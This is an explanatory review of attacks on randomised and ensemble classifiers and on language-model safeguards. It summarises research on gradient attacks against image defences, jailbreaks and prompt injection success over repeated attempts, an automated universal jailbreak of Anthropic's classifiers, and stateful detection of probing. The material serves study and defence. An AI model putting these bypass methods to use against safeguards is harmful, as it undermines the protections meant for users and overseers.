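An attack on the second classifier succeeds with probability 1 − *p*Δ. The attacker chooses whichever attack is more likely to succeed, and the defender minimises that probability by setting *p* = 1/2, which gives a success rate of 1 − Δ/2. Uniform randomisation is therefore optimal even if one classifier is much less accurate than the other, because a targeted attacker needs only one error and the model assumes that every classifier has one.

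With Δ = 1, the formula gives the company's 50 per cent. But two filters that are each wrong on 2 per cent of inputs can disagree on at most 4 per cent, so the attacker succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. In this model, randomising between classifiers helps less as they become more accurate. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend bad classifiers as a remedy. They saw a similar effect when they trained two spam filters on separate sets of features and switched between them at random. Switching made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the training data grew and the filters became more alike.

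The 98 per cent figure probably overstates the attacker's chances in some cases. It is based on the assumption that the filters agree on attack inputs as often as on ordinary ones, but they may disagree more often on inputs designed to fool one of them. The advice to set *p* = 1/2 doesn't depend on this assumption.

Against indiscriminate attacks the advice is usually the opposite. In the simplest version of the model, an attack causes errors on a share *f* of inputs whichever classifier is in use, and the remaining inputs are subject to the classifiers' ordinary error rates, ε₁ and ε₂. The defender's total error is

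*f* + (1 − *f*)(*p*ε₁ + (1 − *p*)ε₂).

Randomising doesn't affect *f*, so the defender should use the more accurate classifier, with exceptions such as when that classifier is also much easier to manipulate. If *f* is 0.3 and the error rates are 5 and 2 per cent, using the better classifier alone gives a total error of 31.4 per cent, while choosing between the two by coin toss gives 32.5 per cent. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the attack works equally well against both classifiers. That assumption is reasonable for a spammer who changes everything in a campaign at once, but not for every indiscriminate attacker.

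Vorobeychik and Li also give a reason to expect attackers to learn the classifiers. If a defender can efficiently learn a good classifier from labelled examples, an attacker can run the same algorithm, using the classifier's answers as labels, to get a copy as close as they like on ordinary inputs. The pseudorandom filters that nobody can feasibly copy don't contradict this, because no defender could learn them from examples either.

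### Can a mixture beat every fixed classifier?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made a stronger claim for randomness in image recognition in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. In their game, the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker can move each input up to a set distance, with a small penalty for each input moved. They proved that no pair of fixed choices is stable. The best attack moves only the inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the zone where those inputs land, but this creates a new boundary, which changes the attacker's best move.

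They also proved that for any fixed classifier, a random mixture of that classifier and the best reply to the attack on it has a lower worst-case error. In their illustration, eight attacks work against the original classifier. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs to move the boundary away from them, prevents five of these but allows four new ones, leaving seven. With an even mixture of the original classifier and the best reply, two of the original attacks always work, the other six work half the time, and three new ones also work half the time, for an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successes.

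This average is for one attempt per attack. If the attacker can retry, the ranking reverses, because all 11 attacks eventually succeed against the mixture, compared with 8 against the original classifier and 7 against the adversarially trained one.

Pinot and colleagues tested the idea by training one network adversarially and a second on attacks against the first. They used the first for 80 per cent of inputs and the second for the rest. The attacker could change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mixture classified 55 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained network, but its accuracy on unaltered images was three percentage points lower.

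The attack in this test used gradients, which measure how much the classifier's error would rise or fall with a small change to each pixel. A white-box attacker can calculate them directly from the parameters. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the error most, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Pinot and colleagues adapted the attack to the mixture by averaging the error over both networks, weighted by how often the defender used each.

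Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that following this average can make the attack fail even when the defence is vulnerable. Suppose an image is 0.9 units from the boundary of each of two linear classifiers, in directions at right angles to each other, and the attacker can move it by 1 unit. Moving it straight towards either boundary fools that classifier, so it succeeds half the time against a defence that picks either classifier with equal probability. But the averaged gradient points diagonally between the two boundaries, and moving the image 1 unit in that direction brings it only 0.71 units closer to each. The image crosses neither boundary, so the averaging attack fails and the defence looks perfectly robust on this image.

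Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. It adds a change to the input designed to fool that classifier, and keeps the change if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC always finds a harmful change if one exists and all the classifiers are right before the attack. They then retested Pinot and colleagues' method with their own networks. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each defence classified correctly.

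| Images and network | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, averaging attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

In every row, the mixture looks better than the single network under the averaging attack but does worse under ARC. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds of using each network, the best choice was to always use the first one, which means not randomising. They also added random restarts to strengthen the averaging attack, but this made it slightly less effective because it optimised the wrong objective more thoroughly.

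None of this refutes Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the exact best reply to an attack. A network trained on attacked images only approximates that reply. Pinot and colleagues had warned that their algorithm came with no guarantee and that better attacks tend to appear.

### Attacking the average

An attacker can easily average over a mixture of two networks, but most randomised image classifiers have too many possible random draws to average over them all. One classifier resizes each image by a random amount and pads it with a random border, and another randomly switches off parts of the network. An attack that follows the gradient for a single draw may fail on the next.

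The standard answer is a method called expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker makes *m* random draws on a private copy of the defence, calculates the gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₘ, and moves the image in the direction of their average,

(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ)/*m*.

The resulting image fools the classifier on most draws, so the attacker doesn't need to know which draw comes next. The averaging takes computing time but no queries to the deployed system, so a query limit doesn't prevent it.

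In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method and two others to examine nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attackers, but none had a proof. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker, which makes harmful inputs harder to find but doesn't remove them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

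| Defence | Images | Accuracy left under attack, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Image transformations, some of them random | ImageNet | 0 |
| Coarser encoding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Detecting attacks by their distance from other inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
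| Defense-GAN, which does the same with another type of model | MNIST | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Adversarial training with attacks on an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the datasets and the permitted changes differ. The last two defences didn't interfere with the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below what the developers had reported.

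Athalye and colleagues also tested random resizing and padding more strictly, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer ten times out of ten. The attack still succeeded on every image, although the defence's developers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as "computationally impossible". The invented company's coin toss worked because no page got past both filters, but here a single altered image could get past nearly every random version of the classifier.

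Several of these defences held against weaker attackers. In their developers' tests, the best image transformations had kept accuracy above 60 per cent, and random resizing and padding had kept it at 32.8 per cent. Resisting a white-box attack did not guarantee safety from a black-box one. The coarser pixel encoding, combined with adversarial training, kept 80 per cent accuracy under its developers' white-box attack, but only 67 per cent when they tried images designed to fool a different network, which requires no knowledge of the defence. A better white-box attack then reduced accuracy to 30 per cent. Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one as a sign that the white-box attack was poor.

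Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but they often used attacks designed for earlier defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences, some of them randomised, and got past all of them. Almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model without the defence. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

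Some randomised defences were so weak that the attacker didn't need to average over several random draws at each step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken with this averaging, known as expectation over transformation, but used only one draw per step. With more steps or smaller ones, the attack still succeeded on between 96 and 100 per cent of images. Each step uses a new draw, so the errors largely cancel over hundreds of small steps. Averaging began to help only against much stronger randomness. When the defence added heavy noise to every pixel, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3 per cent of images, compared with 34.8 per cent for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

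### Learning to tolerate the noise

Adding more randomness to strengthen the defence also makes the classifier less accurate. Developers usually compensate by training the network on randomly altered images until it recognises them. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence. A classifier that gives the same answer for every random version of an image behaves as if the image were unaltered, so the attacker faces the undefended classifier.

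They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. One class is centred on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier checks whether the number is above or below zero. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1. Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. The table applies their formulas to the case where the attacker can move each input by 0.5 and the added number has a standard deviation of 1.

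| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy, per cent | Correct answers that survive an attack, per cent | Accuracy under attack, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that survive, shown in the middle column. This share is highest for the untrained defence and falls back to its starting point as the classifier learns to tolerate the random shift. They proved that this trade-off always holds in their setting. The last column counts every error, and by that measure the shift never helps in this example because it causes more mistakes than it prevents.

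Experiments on photographs followed the same pattern. Researchers took three years to break BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations. Gao and colleagues tested smaller versions with up to six transformations. After they trained the network on transformed images, its ordinary accuracy rose above 90 per cent, but the attack success rate also rose, to nearly 100 per cent of the images the network had classified correctly. The trade-off was similar but weaker when the defence added noise to every pixel. Noise can still support certified guarantees, which rest on a different argument.

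Gao and colleagues think such defences do hinder attackers who have few queries and don't know which transformations are in use. Against attackers who do know, they suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as separate frequency bands in speech recognition, and choosing among classifiers that each use one part. An attacker would then have to defeat all the parts at once. This is the same condition as in the two-filter game, where no single input fools every classifier.

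### Cleaning images with diffusion models

DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, comes closer to meeting that condition than the earlier defences did. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the random draw influenced the cleaned image about 170 times as strongly as small changes to the input did. An attack designed for one draw therefore rarely works on another. When they built attacks on CIFAR-10 images for one draw and tested them with a different one, the classifier was right 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent without an attack.

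Estimates of DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10 have fallen. Its developers reported 70.6 per cent accuracy under attack. According to Liu and Wei, two later studies with better attacks measured about 46 per cent, and a third measured 16.8 per cent when the attacker knew the random draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calculated the exact gradient through the whole cleaning process instead of approximating it, and also found DiffPure weaker than its developers had claimed.

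In Liu and Wei's tests of a similar purifier, accuracy was 71.9 per cent under a plain gradient attack, 59.3 per cent under expectation over transformation, and 23.7 per cent when the attacker knew the random draw. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness comes from randomness. Lucas and colleagues had concluded the opposite after their attack left DiffPure 67 per cent accurate with a fixed noise pattern. A weaker attack on their part would explain the difference, since other researchers have also reported much lower accuracy.

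The way the purifier moves images roughly explains the remaining 23.7 per cent. With the draw fixed, it moves an image further from the original, but it moves all slightly altered versions of that image in nearly the same direction and closer together. The cluster of altered images shrinks to about a quarter of its radius, which shrinks the attacker's change and makes it less likely to cross a decision boundary. More cleaning steps shrink the cluster further, and accuracy against an attacker who knew the draw rose from 0.1 per cent with 10 steps to 35.3 per cent with 150.

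Liu and Wei count only this part as genuine robustness. But if the defender can keep the draw secret, the rest also protects against a single attempt, as the company's coin toss does. This protection disappears when the attacker can retry. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that testing a random defence on one draw underestimates this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and counted an attack as successful if any of several cleaned versions fooled the classifier. By this measure, accuracy under attack fell below 17.19 per cent. A login system might block someone after ten failures, but Kassis and colleagues note that spammers and phishers can often retry without limit.

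They then had the defender clean several copies of each image and take a majority vote, which makes retrying less useful. This restored some robustness against the usual attacks, which make large changes to individual pixels. But smoother changes that spread across neighbouring pixels still reduced accuracy to about zero. These changes only had to leave the picture looking similar and could exceed the usual limit per pixel, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

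Attacking a purifier takes a lot of computing. In a small test, *Keep It Real* (2025) reports attacking 16 images a day on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, against a purifier with only nine cleaning steps. Estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1 per cent. Athalye and colleagues don't count this extra computing as robustness, because a defence that takes ten times as long to break can still be broken.

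More recent tests give little support to randomness on its own. *FlowPure* (2025) compares earlier purifiers with a new one based on another type of generative model. A version trained with random noise did best under the strongest white-box attack, but the paper concludes that none of the methods is practical against such an attacker. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers AI agents that read web-shop pages, where a seller might alter a picture to mislead the agent. When random noise was added to the pages, accuracy was 39.6 per cent against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, but 12.1 per cent against one who did and averaged over only two random draws per step. With JPEG compression, which involves no randomness, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent, so the random defence did hardly better.

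*TARO* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Kassis and colleagues' smooth attack, averaged over 20 draws, reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0 per cent, while the paper's new purifier and one other method remained substantially more robust. But this attack was designed for earlier purifiers, and most of the thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had also passed their developers' adaptive tests.

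## Do language-model safeguards hold against repeated attempts?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Developers allow this randomness to make the text more varied, not to confuse attackers, but attackers can exploit it as they would a randomised filter, by repeating the request.

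Besides jailbreaks, in which users seek help that the model is meant to refuse, language models face prompt injections. In these, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model leak the user's data or send messages on the attacker's behalf.

In both cases the input is open-ended text instead of a fixed list of features. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁰⁰ passages, compared with about 70 trillion combinations of 46 yes/no features. An attacker can also reword a request completely without changing its meaning, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model withstands all small changes to an input, as researchers do with images.

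Developers usually combine several defences. They train the model to refuse, and many add separate classifiers that check the user's input, the model's output or both, and block the conversation if they find something dangerous. An attacker has to get past all of these defences and still receive a correct and useful answer. Checking the output has an advantage similar to detecting malware by its conserved features, because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form.

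### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Many published defences for language models seemed to work almost perfectly in their developers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used three kinds of automatic attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model suggested variations. They also used a contest with over 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the automatic attack they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

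Except for Data Sentinel, the attack success rate in the table is the share of attack goals that the automatic attack achieved.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95 |
| RPO | adds a protective text, optimised against known attacks | 98 |
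| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100 |
| StruQ | trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | check the text with a separate classifier | over 90 each |
| PIGuard | checks the text with a separate classifier | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | tests whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key | over 80 (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
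| MELON | runs the model again on a harmless task and compares its actions | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the design |

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got similar figures with a fixed list of attacks, which succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2 per cent on the same benchmark. The defences were the same in both kinds of test, so the difference in results came from the attacks.

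A fixed list contains attacks that worked against earlier models. Developers often use similar attacks to design or train a defence, so a low score may show only that the defence recognises them. Most of the thirteen image defences that failed in 2020 had faced at least some adaptive attacks from their own developers. Nasr and colleagues found that most language-model defences had not, and considered this worse than image-recognition practice a decade earlier. They argue that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that the most a developer can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

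Using several detectors at once is the nearest equivalent here to an ensemble of classifiers, and the adaptive attacks got past combinations of detectors too. MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing its second task. This secrecy lowered the attacks' success rate from 95 to 76 per cent. Consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, it gave some protection but not enough to rely on.

People did better than the automatic attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The collective figure counts a scenario as broken if any of several hundred people broke it, so it describes a large and varied group, not a typical individual.

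These experiments show that the defences can fail, but not how many queries an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests the attacker also saw the classifier's confidence score, which a company could hide. Three of the four detectors were based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and a company can deploy a much more capable one. The researchers think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

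Newer models resist fixed attacks much better than adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports attacks on three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) using 7,826 harmful requests. The researchers counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it had worked. The institute reports that fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2 per cent of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that adapted to refusals. Most of these successes came within the first one or two revisions, and further revisions added little.

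### How success grows with the number of attempts

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, later attempts would add much more than that. A 0.1 per cent chance per attempt, for example, gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes the curve flatter. Suppose one request in a hundred has a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the other 99 never succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1 per cent, but 1,000 attempts at every request succeed for only 1 per cent of requests, almost all within the first 50 attempts. The same average can therefore mean that repeated attempts eventually get past most refusals or hardly any.

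Attempts are not independent either. If one attempt fails, minor variations of it will probably fail too, which flattens the curve further. Learning from each refusal has the opposite effect because it improves later attempts. An attacker may also find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different requests, which sharply raises the success rate for all of them at once.

The simplest way to measure the effect of repetition is to send the same request each time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues did this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), using 50 harmful requests and Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, none of their three automatic judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, an informal inspection found at least one success for about 21 of the 50 requests (42 per cent).

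The total would be the same if every request had a chance of about 0.5 per cent per answer. But the researchers warn that their experiment doesn't measure this chance, and some requests may have been much easier than others. The model is also old and small, and had no separate classifier to protect it, so the figure is a poor guide to current commercial systems. It does show that a refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence of a refusal on every attempt.

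The automatic judges gave widely different success rates for the same experiment. One counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success and gave a rate of 100 per cent, although some of the answers were incoherent. A classifier trained on human preferences between answers gave 80 per cent. A larger language model, which judged whether each answer was specific and convincing, gave 50 per cent, the closest to the result of the informal inspection.

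A judge that checks 100 answers also has 100 chances to count a harmless one as a success, so part of an apparent rise in attack success with repeated attempts can come from the judge's mistakes.

The choice of judge affects the measured success rate even without many repeats. For one family of attacks, the average success rate across three models was 96.0 per cent when the judge looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 per cent when the judge was the larger language model. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only restated the request.

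Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also give an example in which the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than independence would predict. One attack succeeded for 32 per cent of requests when the model gave one answer to each, and for 66 per cent when it gave five. If every answer had an independent 32 per cent chance of success, five answers would have raised the rate to 85 per cent.

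### Prompt injection in newer models

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests. Some of Anthropic's cards report how often prompt injection succeeds after different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for this late-2025 model from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. The success rate was 4.7 per cent for a single strong attack, 33.6 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after 100.

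The success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on what the model was doing, according to VentureBeat's report on its February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without those safeguards.

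The last column of the table gives the success rate that would follow from the single-attempt rate if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model and test | Attempts | Success, per cent | If independent, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7 | – |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6 | 38 |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63 | 99 |
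| Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8 | – |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6 | over 99.9 |

For Opus 4.5, the first ten attempts succeed almost as often as the simple formula predicts, but the next 90 succeed far less often than it predicts, breaking fewer than half of the cases that survived the first ten. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 0.65 per cent per attempt, roughly a seventh of the initial 4.7 per cent. Attackers break the easy cases early, and the rest are much harder. Still, neither curve had levelled off at a low rate, and an attacker with 100 or 200 attempts succeeded more often than not.

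Success rates have since fallen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a general test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Both rates are far below the 33.6 per cent for ten attempts against Opus 4.5, but the tests may not have been equally difficult.

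The largest improvement was in web browsing. Anthropic had professional testers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of its training. Their success rate was 31 per cent before safeguards, according to the headline of VentureBeat's report. For Opus 5, the reported rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model might face, a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no failures about one time in 20.

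VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. Opus 4.6 had withstood every attack in a coding test, but the newer model is not necessarily weaker, because the attacks on the two models may have differed in strength. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card for Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent, with 200 attempts per scenario.

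An average of 0.41 per cent per attempt is compatible with very different success rates for a persistent attacker. If every scenario had the same independent chance of failing on each attempt, 56 per cent of scenarios would fail at least once in 200 attempts, but only 0.41 per cent would if a few scenarios failed every time and the rest never did. A developer who wants to show that a model withstands repeated attempts therefore has to report the share of scenarios that fail at least once, as well as the average per attempt.

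Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. But when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. Resisting prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a web page, is a different ability from refusing a user's harmful request, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

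Figures for OpenAI and Google are less detailed. The Decoder reports attack success rates of up to 92 per cent against GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both late-2025 models, in the Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 4.5 did better. VentureBeat notes that the Opus 4.8 card separated prompt injection results by type of use and other developers' cards did not. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

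None of these tests goes beyond 200 attempts. They help judge the risk from an attacker who can show a model a few hundred pages or messages, but they don't show what would happen after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented defence against many jailbreak attempts is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate language models that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. When they stop a conversation, the user learns only that it was blocked and gets no score showing how close the attempt came.

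In 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack one version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test and held more than 300,000 chats. Over seven days, four of them obtained harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

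That is about 75,000 chats for each successful participant. The figure isn't a success rate per attempt, because the participants differed in skill and learned as they went. Still, the classifiers withstood far more attempts than any of the prompt injection tests included, from people with a financial reason to succeed. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the search.

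In February 2026 Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that an automated search had found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers. The search used about 660,000 queries, received one bit of information from each, and ran on accounts exempt from bans. It cost $330, not including months of research and development. Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist attackers with less skill and smaller query budgets.

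This result is the closest real-world match to Sethi and colleagues' argument. A safeguard that had withstood nearly all of 300,000 chats with human attackers failed after roughly 600,000 automated queries, when there was no penalty for blocked queries and no limit on their number. The comparison depends on the exemption from bans, because an ordinary user could not count on sending so many blocked queries from one account.

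Anthropic still uses classifiers on its newer models and changes them when someone finds a weakness. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had prompted US export controls.

Like a test against a fixed list of attacks, a figure above 99 per cent for a known technique shows that the repair works against the technique as tested, but not against modified versions. The remaining cases also matter if the classifier fails at random, because attackers can then retry until one attempt succeeds.

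Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic examined the examples and, according to SecurityWeek, replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also found no evidence in recent use that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. The dispute resembles the disagreement between automatic judges, because a model can answer a request without giving an attacker any real help.

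In its September 2026 cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Less serious or unreported jailbreaks may still exist. Anthropic deliberately set a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, so they block some harmless requests. They did so less often than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's.

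Anthropic keeps this division in its November 2026 release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is less protected and organisations must apply to use it. Offering Mythos separately lets Anthropic make Fable's classifiers stricter without denying every biologist and security researcher the help those classifiers block.

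Anthropic doesn't rely on its classifiers to stop every attack. For chemical and biological risks, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, monitoring for threats, and ways to fix weaknesses quickly. With these measures in place, Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons low "but still not negligible".

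## Can a defender detect the probing and cut it off?

The automated search that found a universal jailbreak in February 2026 sent hundreds of thousands of similar queries from accounts exempt from bans. A provider that judges each query on its own may never notice such a pattern. Stateful monitoring, which judges each query together with earlier ones, gives the provider a chance to stop the search before it succeeds.

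### Why probing leaves a trace

An attacker looking for a decision boundary has to send inputs close to it, and therefore close to one another. In a binary search for a filter's threshold, the eleventh to twentieth pages differ in value by at most about a thousandth of the scale, and the filter rejects about half of them. Ordinary users rarely submit ten almost identical pages. Learning a linear filter with 46 features produces even more near-identical pages, because most of the roughly 460 queries are copies of one page with a single feature changed, so any two copies differ in at most two features.

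Attacks on image classifiers leave similar trails. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) explain in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that such an attack changes the image in small steps and, if it receives only labels, has to try many slightly different images to choose each step. One attack in their tests used about 14,700 queries to alter a single image successfully, and another used about 325,000.

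Some attacks give a defender little or no probing to detect. An attacker can train a substitute classifier, design an altered image on it, and send only the finished image to the real system. An attacker who will settle for any error doesn't need to search at all. Chen and colleagues point out that their own classifier was 92 per cent accurate, so someone sending it ordinary images would find an error after about 13 images. Monitoring for probes, like randomisation, therefore helps more against targeted attacks than against indiscriminate ones.

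### Comparing each image with earlier ones

Chen and colleagues built a detector for images using an idea related to Barreno and colleagues' 2006 proposal to watch for clusters of queries. The detector saves every query from each account for a limited time. Storing whole images would take up space and risk users' privacy, so a neural network first converts each image into a list of 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained the network to give similar lists to images that look alike to a person, even if one is slightly rotated or shifted.

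For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar saved queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of an attack. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag only 0.1 per cent of the classifier's training images if someone sent them in random order. Once a query is flagged, the provider closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out what triggered the ban.

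Two standard attacks succeeded on every image, but they set off averages of 288 and 6,377 detections per success. That is about one detection every 51 queries, close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, altering one image takes hundreds or thousands of accounts. Chen and colleagues also adapted the attacks to avoid detection, but the most effective version still set off 97 detections per success.

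These numbers matter only if accounts are hard to replace. Chen and colleagues assume that they are somewhat hard to get because each requires, for example, a valid credit card or phone number. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that attackers control many accounts and internet addresses, and switch to another after a ban. Its detector therefore compares each image with recent queries from all users. It uses a one-way function to convert small samples of the image into short codes. Slightly different versions of an image share most of these codes, so the detector only has to count matches, which is fast even with millions of stored queries.

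Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. It rejected each query it flagged, so attackers gained nothing by switching accounts. Persistent attackers succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time against the 2019 detector and never against Blacklight. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that, for each of four such detectors, including Blacklight, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

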